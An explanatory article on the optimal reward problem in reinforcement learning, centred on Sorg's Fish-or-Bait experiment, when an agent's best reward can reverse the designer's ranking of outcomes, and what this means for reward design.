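# Why the best reward for an agent can rank outcomes differently from its designer, and what follows for specifying rewards

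## What does a reward function do, and when do two of them rank things alike?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The program's designer has to write the rule that produces the reward. The designer could reuse the rule by which they will judge the finished program, such as one point for a won game of chess and nothing for a loss. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward rule, whatever it looks like, that makes the program score highest by the designer's rule. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, showed that reusing the designer's rule can fall well short of the best result for a program with limited time or computing power. In one of his experiments, the best reward rule ranked two outcomes in the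 opposite order from the designer's.

### Agents, histories and returns

The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then produces the next observation. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each situation. The rule can be random, so a robot at a fork might turn left seven times in ten. Because the policy and the environment can both involve chance, one policy can lead to many histories, each with its own probability. In many textbook problems, the latest observation contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Such an observation is called a *state*, and the problem is called a Markov decision process.

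A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the *return* combines those numbers into a single number for a whole history. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the most common definition of return, a sum in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return, and one five hundred steps ahead adds less than 0.01. Other designers use the plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or the average per step. Because the same policy can produce different histories by chance, designers compare policies by *expected return*, the average over all those histories, weighted by probability.

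The *horizon* is the number of steps that count. The term can be ambiguous, because the period over which the designer judges the agent, how far ahead the agent plans and how long it trains can all differ. Sorg points out that designers often train an agent on discounted return and then score it on the undiscounted sum.

*Q-learning* is the learning method in the first experiments on the optimal reward problem. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the discounted reward still to come if the agent takes that action there and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it updates the entry:

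Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If every entry in the table starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a first reward of 1 raises the entry for the state and action that earned it to 0.1. If the agent comes the same way again, the entry for the step before rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The effect of a reward spreads back one step at a time, so long chains of actions take many visits to learn. On most steps the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. Under standard conditions the table converges to the correct values as experience grows without limit, but a finite run isn't guaranteed to reach them.

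### One function, two jobs

Reward has two uses. The agent learns from it through the update rule, so changing r changes how the agent behaves. The designer also adds up reward after the run to judge how well the agent did. Standard practice uses one function for both, and Sorg starts from the point that this isn't necessary. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then looks for a reward that will get Bob to do it. The paper describes steering the agent with reward as laying "bread crumbs".

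An agent's designer usually programs the component that computes the reward, and can adjust it like any other part of the agent. Sorg observes that the external critic often shown in diagrams of reinforcement learning rarely exists. In his chess example, a reward for winning and a penalty for losing match the designer's aim exactly, but they arrive only once per game, which makes them hard to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen arrives sooner and may help the agent learn, even though the designer does not value taking queens for its own sake.

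So there are two functions to keep apart. The *designer's reward*, R_O, is the one by which the designer judges results, and its total over the period that counts is the *designer's return*. The *agent's reward*, R, is the one the agent learns from or plans with. The designer picks R from some set of candidates, the search set, and the optimal reward is

R* = argmax over R of E[designer's return | agent trained with R]

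The designer runs the agent with each candidate reward function R, scores the resulting histories by the designer's own reward, and keeps the candidate with the highest expected score. R affects the score only through what it makes the agent do.

Suppose a designer tries three rewards on the same agent, and the runs earn averages of 40, 25 and 70, measured by the designer's own reward, R_O. The third reward is optimal within that set, so it is R*, even if the values it assigns are very different from R_O's. If the agent that earned 40 was trained on R_O itself, the designer gains 30 by using the third reward instead. If R_O had scored highest, it would itself be R*. The one general guarantee is that when the search set contains R_O, R* earns the designer at least as much as R_O does. This follows because the best member of a set is at least as good as any other member. The proof assumes nothing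 about how clever the agent is, or about whether agent and designer add up rewards in the same way.

This guarantee is modest, though. "At least as much" allows a tie, and the comparison holds only for one agent in one environment over one evaluation period. Changing any of these can change which reward does best. The guarantee also applies only to the true optimum, which designers can rarely find. Sorg had to estimate returns from repeated simulated runs over a grid of candidate rewards, so the rewards he reports are approximately optimal.

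The idea began with animals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave evolutionary fitness the role of the designer's goal. Fitness measures the success of a whole lifetime, while the animal learns from whatever rewards evolution has built into it. In one of their simulations, fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that rewards differ only by degree in how directly they relate to evolutionary success. Sorg, whose advisers were Singh and Lewis, recast the problem for a human designer. He replaced the earlier work's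 range of possible environments with a single one, which is just as general because a random draw at the start of the run can decide which environment the agent is in.

### Ranking events, histories and policies

The thirst penalty raises the question of when an agent's reward still agrees with its designer's. One natural test is whether the agent's reward is *order-preserving*, meaning that it ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when the designer's reward does. What this requires depends on whether X and Y are single events, which the reward scores directly; whole histories, which it scores by return; or policies, which it scores by expected return.

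On each round, a delivery robot delivers nothing, a letter or a parcel, and the designer's rewards for these events are 0, 1 and 3. If the robot's rewards are 0, 2 and 3 instead, the two reward functions still rank single events the same way, with a parcel above a letter and a letter above nothing.

Suppose the robot works for two rounds and its rewards are added without a discount. Two letters earn 2 by the designer's reward and 4 by the agent's, while a parcel followed by an idle round earns 3 by both. The designer's reward therefore ranks the parcel history higher and the agent's ranks the two letters higher, even though both rewards put individual events in the same order. This is a *reversal* at the level of histories.

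Two rewards can rank policies differently even when they rank histories alike. Suppose the work lasts a single round, so that each history is one event and the two rewards rank all histories alike. One policy delivers a letter for certain. Another tries to deliver a parcel, succeeds half the time, and otherwise delivers nothing. The designer's expected return is 1 for the first policy and 1.5 for the second. Under the agent's reward, the expected returns are 2 and 1.5, so the first policy ranks higher. Raising the letter's reward from 1 to 2 changed the ranking of gambles without changing the ranking of certain outcomes.

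This is because a ranking of sure outcomes fixes only which outcome is better, while a ranking of gambles also fixes how much better it is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in decision theory, by which the numbers behind a consistent ranking of gambles are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of another constant. Doubling all the robot's rewards, to 0, 2 and 6, therefore preserves the ranking at every level, but stretching one gap and shrinking another can change the ranking of gambles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when people infer a reward from comparisons of sure histories, even error-free comparisons carry too little information to determine the best policy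 if the environment involves chance.

That theorem allows a constant to be added to the return of a whole history, but designers can easily go wrong by adding a constant to the reward at every step. If all histories have the same length n, adding c per step keeps the ranking because it raises every return by the same amount, which is n · c without discounting and c · (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) with a discount factor γ. If lengths differ, longer histories gain more from a positive c. For example, if a two-step run earns 3 in total and a six-step run earns 2, adding 1 per step changes the totals to 5 and 8, which reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for fragments of histories of any length. Apart from changes to steps that can never happen, a change to the reward can keep the order only if it leaves zero rewards at zero. This is because an empty fragment earns zero,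 so whether it ranks above or below a single step depends on the sign of that step's reward. Bowling and colleagues likewise find that the reward per step can be multiplied by a positive number but, unlike the value of a whole history, can't have a constant added.

Adding a constant to every reward can change what a learner does even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. If a Q-learning agent's table starts at zero and every reward is slightly negative, the actions it has tried will have lower estimated values than those it hasn't, so it will explore more. Two reward functions can therefore rank every history the same way and still lead to different behavior over a short run.

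The thirst experiment shows that a reward can agree with fitness about single events and still contradict it over a whole run. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and 0.5 or more whenever the agent was not hungry. No hungry state ranks above a fed one, so for single events the reward only breaks ties that fitness leaves open. But over a hundred steps, a run with one meal (worth at most 1.0), ten steps of plain hunger and 89 of hunger with thirst totals at most −3.55, while a run spent entirely beside the water, hungry but never thirsty, totals −1. The reward therefore ranks the second run higher, although fitness ranks the first higher because it contains a meal.

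Two rewards can rank all policies alike and still fail another of these tests. Suppose one of the robot's actions delivers a letter or a parcel with equal chance, and the robot has no other way to deliver either. The designer's reward gives 1 for a letter and 3 for a parcel, while the agent's gives 3 for a letter and 1 for a parcel. The action's average reward is 2 in both cases, so every policy has the same expected return, even though the two rewards rank the deliveries in opposite orders. This agreement depends on the odds. If parcels turn up nine times in ten, the average is 2.8 under the designer's reward and 1.2 under the agent's. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment alike if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: changing the rewards for individual results while keeping the average reward of each action in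 each state the same, multiplying by a positive constant, and potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a number attached to each state.

All this assumes that a reward can express what the designer wants. Sorg makes this assumption, but Abel and colleagues show that it sometimes fails. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states and rejects any that takes the same action in both. If the agent's actions don't affect how much time it spends in each state, a policy's return is one number for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. The returns of the two accepted policies then have the same sum as the returns of the two rejected ones, so the accepted policies cannot both earn more than both rejected ones. No reward that depends only on the current state and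 action can therefore express what this designer wants.

Many designers only want the agent's reward to have the same best policy as their own. Skalse and Abate note that this is a weaker condition than agreement on the full ranking, since rewards with the same best policy can still rank the other policies differently. Suppose three policies score 0, 1 and 3 under the designer's reward and 1, 0 and 3 under the agent's. An agent that finds the third policy serves the designer equally well under either reward. If it runs out of time before finding the third and takes the better of the other two, it chooses the second policy under the designer's reward, which the designer scores at 1, but the first under its own, which the designer scores at 0.

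## What did the Fish-or-Bait experiment find?

In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, Sorg gave a learning agent a limited number of steps and searched for the reward that would lead it to produce the most value for the designer in that time. The agent could live on worms, which are easy to get, or learn to use them as bait for fish, which the designer values 25 times as highly. He repeated the search for runs of different lengths. When the run was long enough for the agent to learn to fish but too short for learning to be worthwhile, the best reward he found was high for eating worms and negative for eating fish.

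### The grid, the food and the agent

The environment is a 6 × 6 grid. Worms lie in the top right corner and fish in the bottom right, and neither runs out. Barriers between some squares force the agent to take detours. The agent can move one square north, south, east or west. If it tries to move into a barrier or off the grid, it stays where it is.

The agent has two other actions, pick-up and eat. In the worm corner, pick-up leaves the agent carrying a worm, and it can carry only one at a time. If it chooses eat in the worm corner, it eats a worm. In the fish corner, it eats a fish if it is carrying a worm, and otherwise nothing happens. Anywhere else, it eats the worm it is carrying, if it has one, and is left without bait.

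The agent is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. It observes its square, its hunger level and whether it is carrying a worm, which is all it needs to know to act well. That makes at most 36 × 3 × 2 = 216 states, and with six actions the Q-learning table has at most 1,296 entries. The table is small, so the difficulty of learning to fish comes from the long chain of actions the agent must get right before it gets its first fish.

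The designer's reward is 1.0 for each fish, 0.04 for each worm and 0 for every famished step. The designer's return is the plain sum of these rewards over the horizon, the length of the run. Sorg used 50 horizons, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps at intervals of 1,000. He points out that such a horizon can equivalently be described as the point when the designer stops counting rewards or the point when the environment enters a state that never yields anything again. Varying the horizon therefore tests how the optimal reward depends on both the designer's goal and the environment.

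The agent learns by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1, a random action on 10% of steps and a Q-table that starts at zero. It cannot observe how many steps are left, and its discount factor gives little weight to anything several hundred steps away, whether the run lasts 1,000 steps or 50,000. So the agent cannot work out that a run is too short for fishing. The designer knows the horizon, but in this experiment can use that knowledge only by changing the reward.

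### Searching for the best reward

Each candidate reward assigns one number to each of the three hunger levels. Sorg tried 39 values for each level: zero, the multiples of 0.01 up to 0.1, the multiples of 0.1 from 0.2 to 1, and the negatives of all of these. That gives 39³ = 59,319 candidates, including the designer's own reward. Keeping the values between −1 and 1 loses nothing. If the table starts at zero, multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number multiplies every later entry by that number, and the agent still picks the same actions. Sorg's reported returns are means over 200 runs.

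Sorg also needed a fair version of the designer's reward for comparison. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change how the agent explores, but it doesn't change how these equally long runs rank. The plain values 1.0, 0.04 and 0 might therefore do badly only because they combine poorly with a table of zeros. If so, the designer would need to encode the same goal better rather than give the agent a different one. As a control, Sorg used the rewards 1.0 + c, 0.04 + c and c, and chose the best c between −1 and 1 separately for each horizon.

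With a discount factor of 0.99, adding a constant c to every reward changes the discounted sum by c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as starting every entry in the table at 5. Eating worms forever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. An agent that starts at 5 expects more from any action it hasn't tried than it would get from worms, so it keeps trying new actions.

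Earlier experiments suggest that a control without this constant would have been too weak. In the thirst experiment, Singh and colleagues found that the simplest fitness-based reward, positive for a meal and zero otherwise, did very poorly. They attributed this to the lack of negative rewards, which give the agent an extra push to explore. In a later experiment, where the agent had to open boxes to get food, they also found that the best reward based on fitness alone gave a small penalty for every hungry step.

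### Three ranges of horizon

The optimal reward changes twice as the horizon grows, and the agent's diet changes once:

| Horizon (steps) | Agent's reward for a worm | Agent's reward for a fish | Main source of the designer's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | small, positive | zero | worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | large, positive | large, negative | worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | large, negative | large, positive | fish |

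The first change comes at about 12,000 steps because the agent takes roughly that long to learn to fish, even with a reward that favors fishing. In a shorter run it catches very few fish, so the reward for a fish hardly affects the result, and the search returned zero for it. A small reward for worms is enough to keep the agent in the worm corner. This reward function ranks a worm above a fish, which reverses the designer's ranking of single events but has little effect on what the agent does.

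In runs of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to make up for the worms it missed while learning, so the designer does better if it never starts. But the agent may start by accident, if random actions leave it carrying a worm and then take it to the fish corner. Under the designer's reward, a fish caught this way counts for as much as 25 worms. As that value spreads back through the table, the agent learns to fish, even though the run is too short to make learning worthwhile. If the reward penalizes fish instead, the agent learns from the same accident to avoid them.

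The reversal in this range also holds for whole histories. If two runs have the same length and meals at the same moments, but one has only fish and the other only worms, the designer's reward ranks the fish run higher and the agent's reward ranks the worm run higher. The agent is famished at the same steps in both runs, so the reward for those steps doesn't affect either ranking.

In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward found clearly reverses the designer's ranking of two events. The earlier experiments showed no reversal this clear. Like the best reward in the thirst experiment, the one Singh and colleagues found in the boxes experiment never ranked a hungry state above a fed one. In the version with food available from the start, it gave a hungry agent up to 0.2 for a box that was just opening and at least 0.3 for a meal.

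The second change is abrupt. Nearly all of the designer's return comes from worms at a horizon of 25,000 steps, but from fish at 26,000. To show why, Sorg followed two agents, one given the best reward for 25,000 steps and the other the best for 26,000. The first soon found the worms and from then on earned the designer a steady 0.04 per step. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but then earned more per step, and its total passed the first agent's by about step 26,000. The crossing point depends on how long the learning takes and how fast each agent earns.

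From 26,000 steps on, a penalty for eating worms helps because the agent needs a worm to get a fish. It has to pick one up in the worm corner and carry it past the barriers without eating it. Under the designer's reward, it could eat the worm at any point on the way and immediately receive 0.04.

This temptation can grow strong under the Q-learning rule. The first worm raises the entry for eating in that state from 0 to only 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. But an agent that has just eaten a worm can eat another on the next step, so each update also includes the value of eating again, and the entry climbs towards 4. After 1,000 worms in a row, it is about 2.5. The agent won't regularly choose pick-up over eat until the entry for pick-up is higher than that, and pick-up gets its value only from a fish many steps later. If worms carry a penalty from the start, the entry for eating never builds up this way.

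### Comparison with the designer's own reward

With the best constant added, the designer's reward gets the agent to fish only at horizons of about 40,000 steps or more, while the optimal reward does so from 26,000. At horizons between these, the agent with the optimal reward catches fish while the other still does best on worms, and the gap between their returns widens quickly as the horizon grows. Beyond 40,000 steps, the optimal reward stays ahead by about 450, the equivalent of 450 fish. The returns that Sorg plots stay below 3,000, so this is a gain of more than a sixth over the designer's reward.

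The lead stops growing at 40,000, so a longer run seems to benefit both agents about equally once both are fishing. The lead probably comes from the learning period, which the optimal reward shortens.

The constant c also changes at the same horizon, about 40,000 steps. The best version of the designer's reward gives worms a slightly positive value at shorter horizons, but at longer ones c is below −0.04, which makes the value slightly negative. A worm is still 0.04 better than nothing, and with unlimited time the agent would learn the same policy as before. But the negative value leads the agent to try other actions early in the run, and the optimal reward's much larger penalty on worms has a similar effect.

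The horizon at which the switch from worms to fish occurs also depends on how the agent explores. When Sorg raised the share of random actions, the switch moved to longer horizons, because a random action can make the agent eat the worm it is carrying as bait. If random actions are chosen equally from all six available, an agent that acts randomly 10% of the time eats by accident on about one step in 60. If the walk to the fish takes ten steps, the worm survives about 85% of walks. With 30% random actions, it survives only about 60%, and random moves also make the walk longer.

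So two designers with the same goal and environment can need opposite rewards if their agents differ. At a horizon of 26,000 steps, the best reward favors fish for Sorg's standard agent but still favors worms for an agent that acts at random often enough.

### How strong is the evidence?

The agent earned more with the optimal reward than with the control at every horizon, but the difference was small up to 25,000 steps. This range includes every horizon at which the optimal reward penalizes fish and rewards worms. A large difference was hardly possible at those horizons, because the agent does best by eating worms with either reward, and worms yield at most 0.04 per step, or 800 in a run of 20,000 steps. The penalty on fish can save only the steps that the agent would otherwise lose by experimenting with fishing.

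Chance may account for some of this small difference. Sorg gives no error bars or significance tests, whereas Singh and colleagues tested their comparisons in the thirst experiment and reported p-values below 10⁻⁵. The winning reward had the highest of 59,319 noisy averages, so luck probably raised its score. The control had only one constant to adjust, so fewer candidates could score well by luck. A search like this could produce a small lead even if the two rewards were equally good. The usual remedy is to test the winning reward again on fresh runs, and Sorg does not say whether he did.

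The penalty on fish itself is less likely to be an accident. Each of the 14 horizons from 12,000 to 25,000 was a separate experiment, and Sorg reports a heavy penalty across the whole range. If the fish value had made no difference, the search would more likely have returned zero, as it did for shorter runs, or a mix of positive and negative values. So the penalty probably helps, though not by much.

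At long horizons the gain is large, but it's less clear that the agent's reward reverses any of the designer's rankings. From 26,000 steps on, both rewards rank a fish above a worm. Their rankings would differ only if the agent's reward put eating a worm below eating nothing, which depends on the value for being famished. Sorg plots the optimal values for fish and worms but not for being famished. The famished value could in principle be even lower than the value for worms, in which case both rewards would rank fish, worm and nothing in the same order.

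The spacing of the candidate values makes this unlikely. Values below −0.1 are 0.1 apart, so if a heavily penalized worm ranked above being famished, it would be at least 0.1 better. A fish could be at most 2 better than being famished, because all values lie between −1 and 1. Measured from being famished, a fish would then be worth at most 20 times as much as a worm, compared with 25 times under the designer's reward. Such a reward would make worms more tempting, but Sorg says the penalty is meant to do the opposite. Long horizons therefore probably put worms below being famished, or level with it, but this is an inference from the design of the search, and Sorg does not report it as a result.

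Another limitation is that Sorg fixed the learning rate at 0.1 and, except in the test of random actions, the share of random actions at 10%. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues scored each reward at its best combination of these two settings from a coarse grid. Without such tuning, some of the lead of 450 could come from settings that happen to suit one reward better. Fewer random actions make fishing easier to learn, so tuning their share for the designer's reward might have narrowed the lead somewhat.

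The results also leave out the computation needed for the search. Running each of the 59,319 candidates once for 26,000 steps takes more than 1.5 billion steps, and the resulting reward lets the agent take up fishing at a horizon 14,000 steps shorter. A designer able to simulate that many steps could have trained the agent for far longer on the original reward, unless something outside the designer's control fixed the length of the run. Sorg calls the brute-force search inefficient and develops a faster method later in the dissertation. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, described the results up to then as only "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, meaning that rewards exist under which a limited agent does better.

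The control covers only constant shifts of the designer's reward. This limitation matters less for rewards that depend on hunger alone. The designer values one fish the same as 25 worms, so a reward that ranks all runs of equal length as the designer does must also value them equally. The reward for a fish must therefore exceed the reward for nothing by 25 times as much as the reward for a worm does. Only adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number preserve this ratio, and multiplying has no effect on this agent.

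The control leaves out rewards that also depend on where the agent is or whether it is carrying a worm. Some of these could guide the agent towards the fish without changing how policies rank. It also leaves out rewards that keep the designer's order of fish, then worms, then eating nothing, but change the gaps between their values. The main search included 9,139 of these, the number of ways to choose three different values from 39. None of them performed best in the middle range of horizons, but Sorg doesn't report how close the best of them came. He concludes only that an optimal reward need not preserve the designer's order. Showing that a reversal is sometimes unavoidable requires an example small enough that we can work out what the agent would do under every possible reward.

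## Why can a reward that reverses the designer's ranking be the best one?

A reward that reverses the designer's ranking can be the best one for two reasons. The first is *slack*, where the agent never acts on the part of the ranking that the reversal affects, so the reversal does not make the result worse for the designer. The second is *compensation*, where the reversal cancels out a predictable mistake by the agent, so the designer gets a better result than the right order would bring. Only compensation can make a reversal necessary, because for some agents every reward that preserves the designer's order gives a worse result.

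### Slack

If an agent always finds the option with the highest reward, only the top of the ranking affects what it does. If three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the designer, rewards of 3, 1 and 2 work as well as the designer's own values. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. The designer's own ranking is one of 362,880 that put the designer's favorite first, and all of these give the designer the same return.

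So a reversal found by a search for the best reward may mean very little. Almost every candidate tied for first place contains a reversal somewhere, and the search picks among them by chance. This happened in the shortest runs of Fish-or-Bait, where the agent caught so few fish that the reward for catching them hardly mattered.

Even a learner that hasn't yet found the top option may need only part of the ranking. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a case where the designer sets a new reward each time the learner changes its policy. The learner starts by choosing every action equally often. The first reward is low for the worst action and equally high for the others, so the learner drops the worst one. The next reward is low for the two worst actions, so the learner drops the second-worst too. With four actions, the probability of the best one rises from 1/4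 to 1/3 and then to 1/2. At each stage the remaining actions have the same reward, so an observer who saw only the current reward couldn't tell which of them the designer prefers.

The reward has no room to depart from the designer's ranking when the agent may have to settle for the second-best option, for example because it runs out of time before finding the best one.

### A case where the order has to be reversed

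Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe act and a risky one. The designer's reward is 1 if the risky act succeeds, 0 if it fails, and 0.2 for the safe act. The true chance of success is 0.05, so the risky act yields 0.05 on average, which is worse than the safe act. But the agent is wrongly certain that the risky act will succeed, and because it chooses only once, it can't learn otherwise before choosing.

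Let the agent's own rewards be r_success, r_safe and r_failure. The agent expects the risky act to earn

1 · r_success + 0 · r_failure = r_success

so it simply compares r_success with r_safe. That leaves three cases:

- If r_success is higher, as in every order-preserving reward, the agent takes the risk and the designer earns 0.05 on average.
- If r_safe is higher, the agent plays safe and the designer earns 0.2.
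- If the two are equal, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it tosses a coin, the designer earns 0.125 on average.

These cases cover every possible reward, so the only rewards that guarantee 0.2 are those that rank the safe outcome above success, the reverse of the designer's order. The reward for failure makes no difference, even if it is a penalty of a million, because the agent multiplies it by zero.

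The designer might try to avoid the reversal by penalizing the risky act itself instead of its result. Suppose the agent loses c whenever it takes the risk. It then expects 1 − c from the risky act and 0.2 from the safe one, so it is indifferent at c = 0.8 and prefers the safe act only if c is larger. But with any larger penalty, a risky run that succeeds totals less than the 0.2 from a safe run, so the reward still reverses the designer's ranking.

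The reward reverses the designer's ranking of outcomes, which in this example are also whole histories, but it need not reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose the reward is 0.1 for success, 0.2 for the safe act and 0 for failure. At the true odds, the risky act has an expected return of 0.005 and the safe act 0.2, so this reward ranks the two acts as the designer does. Because the agent weighs the outcomes with the wrong probabilities, it ranks the acts correctly only if the reward changes the order of the outcomes.

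### When changing the gaps is enough

Now suppose the agent believes that the risky act succeeds half the time. With the designer's own reward, the agent expects 0.5 from the risky act and still takes it. But if the reward for failure drops from 0 to −1, the agent expects 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0 and chooses the safe 0.2. The designer gets the best available result, and only the spacing between the rewards has changed, since success still ranks above safety and safety above failure.

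To see how far this works, let b be the chance of success the agent believes in. It plays safe when

b · (r_success − r_safe) < (1 − b) · (r_safe − r_failure)

In an order-preserving reward, both gaps are positive, and the lower gap must be more than b/(1 − b) times the upper one to deter the agent. At b = 0.5 it must exceed the upper gap, at 0.9 it must be more than nine times as large, and at 0.99 more than 99 times. The designer's reward has a lower gap of 0.2 and an upper gap of 0.8, so it deters the agent only if b is below 0.2. Some order-preserving reward deters the agent at any b below 1, but none does at b = 1. A search over a coarse grid of values can miss very uneven spacings, so it may return a reversal even when a finer grid would contain an order-preserving reward that does just as well.

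The same reasoning covers any number of outcomes, ranked by the designer in levels from worst to best. An agent's expected return from an act is the lowest reward plus, for each higher level, the increase in reward over the level below times the agent's believed chance of reaching that level or better. If the agent thinks the right act is more likely than the wrong act to reach some level or better, the designer can widen the gap in reward just below that level until the agent chooses correctly. If there is no such level, the agent thinks the wrong act is at least as likely to reach every level or better, which economists call stochastic dominance, and no reward that preserves the designer's ranking can put the right act ahead.

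So if an agent misjudges the odds, the designer may only need to change the gaps between rewards, without changing their order. In a single choice like this one, the designer has to reverse the ranking only if the agent sees no way in which the right act is better. The Fish-or-Bait agent also missed something relevant, since it couldn't represent how many steps remained, but this doesn't prove that its reward had to reverse the designer's ranking.

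The rule covers a single choice, but real agents use one reward for many choices. Suppose the agent also meets a second gamble with the same outcomes, which really does succeed half the time. The designer wants the agent to take this second gamble, which is worth 0.5, but the penalty of −1 makes it refuse both. If both gambles look the same to the agent, no reward for their outcomes, however it ranks them, can make the agent accept one and refuse the other. The penalty gains the designer 0.15 whenever the bad gamble comes up and loses 0.3 whenever the good one does, so it helps overall only if the bad gamble is more than twice as common.

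### Why an unbounded agent gains nothing

The new reward helped the wrongly certain agent only because the agent was wrong. Sorg makes the point general by comparing four agents. In each case the designer makes the best choice of everything else about the agent, such as its learning rate or how far ahead it plans. The four differ in whether the designer faces limits on computing power and program design, and in whether the agent gets the designer's reward or the optimal one:

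| | Best agent within the limits | Best agent without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B |
| Optimal reward | C | D |

Lifting the limits only adds agents to choose from, so B earns the designer at least as much as A, and D at least as much as C. The optimal reward is chosen from a set that includes the designer's own reward, so C earns at least as much as A, and D at least as much as B.

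But D can't do better than B. Whatever D does, it follows some rule that leads from histories to actions. A designer without limits could build an agent that has the designer's reward and follows the same rule, however much computing that takes. So

A ≤ C ≤ B = D

A better reward can add at most the difference between A and B, which is the designer's loss from the agent's limits. This loss shrinks to zero as the limits ease. In the example of the risky act, A earns 0.05 and the other three earn 0.2, so the reversed reward recovers the whole loss. With an unbounded agent, some rewards that reverse parts of the designer's ranking can do as well as the designer's own reward, but none can do better.

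The earlier paper *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presented the equality of B and D only as a conjecture. It also distinguished an agent with the settings a designer happens to favor from one with the best settings possible within the limits. Its experiments compared rewards on the first kind of agent, because finding the best settings is intractable. They therefore show that a new reward improves a given agent, but not whether the designer could have gained as much by improving the agent instead.

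The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to find the reward. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), which discusses the optimal reward problem under the heading of bounded rationality, notes that later work weighs the computing used to find a better reward against the computing used to plan the next action.

### Searching for hidden food

The agent in Fish-or-Bait had limited time. Sorg's foraging experiments test other limits, including how far the agent can plan, what it can observe and what its model can represent. He scored agents by their average return per step over 200,000 steps, so that slow early learning would matter little, and averaged the results over 200 runs.

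In one experiment, each row of a 3 × 3 grid is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 per worm eaten. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the worm's square.

The agent learns a model by counting. If it has stepped into a square ten times and found a worm there twice, it puts the chance of finding one there at 0.2. It then uses this model to plan as far ahead as necessary. But it wrongly treats its latest observation as all there is to know. It keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal, although the worm can't be in any of those.

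With the designer's reward, this agent got stuck. Singh and colleagues found that it ate 1.1 worms on average over a life of 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random. They describe the model as hallucinating food in places where the agent has found it before. Suppose the agent finds its first worm on stepping into the end of the top corridor. The next worm is elsewhere, but the agent has only found food in that square, so it steps out and back in. Its estimate of the chance of finding food there falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. That is still higher than the model's estimate for places where the agent has never found food, so the agent keeps returning.

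The optimal reward adds a bonus for novelty. The agent keeps track of c, the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation, and earns 0.989 · (1 − 1/c). It earns a further 0.147 for having eaten. Repeating an action on the next step earns no bonus, repeating it after two steps earns half the maximum, and repeating it after twenty steps earns 95% of the maximum. The bonus keeps the agent moving from corridor to corridor, and the small reward for eating is enough to make it eat what it finds.

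With this optimal reward, the designer's return rose from 0.0000086 per step to 0.0745, more than 8,000 times as much. The ratio is so large mainly because the stuck agent did so badly. Moving at random earned 0.0060, and the optimal reward produced about 12 times that. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked earned 0.1153, and the optimal reward produced nearly two-thirds of that.

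### Avoiding places the agent models badly

In the Dark Room, the agent can see the worm from anywhere, and the worm is always in the top right or bottom right corner. Two squares in the middle of the map are dark, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both. If the agent enters from the top and turns back, it comes out at the top. But the agent's model uses counts that combine visits to both squares, so it predicts some chance of coming out at the bottom. With the designer's reward, the agent repeatedly went in and out on the same side and earned 0.0138 per step.

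The optimal reward gives 0.267 for eating and subtracts 0.963 times a measure of how badly the agent's model predicts the current step. The agent computes this measure by squaring a running average of its signed prediction errors, which separates bad modeling from ordinary chance. On normal squares, a move fails one time in ten. If the model puts the chance of success at 0.9, each success counts as an error of +0.1 and each failure as −0.9, so nine successes and one failure cancel out. In the dark, errors of the same sign come in runs, so the average stays away from zero. The reward also includes a small bonus, with a weight of 0.047, for actions the agent has rarely tried. The model is wrong everywhere at the start, and without the bonus the penalty could keep the agent from exploring at all.

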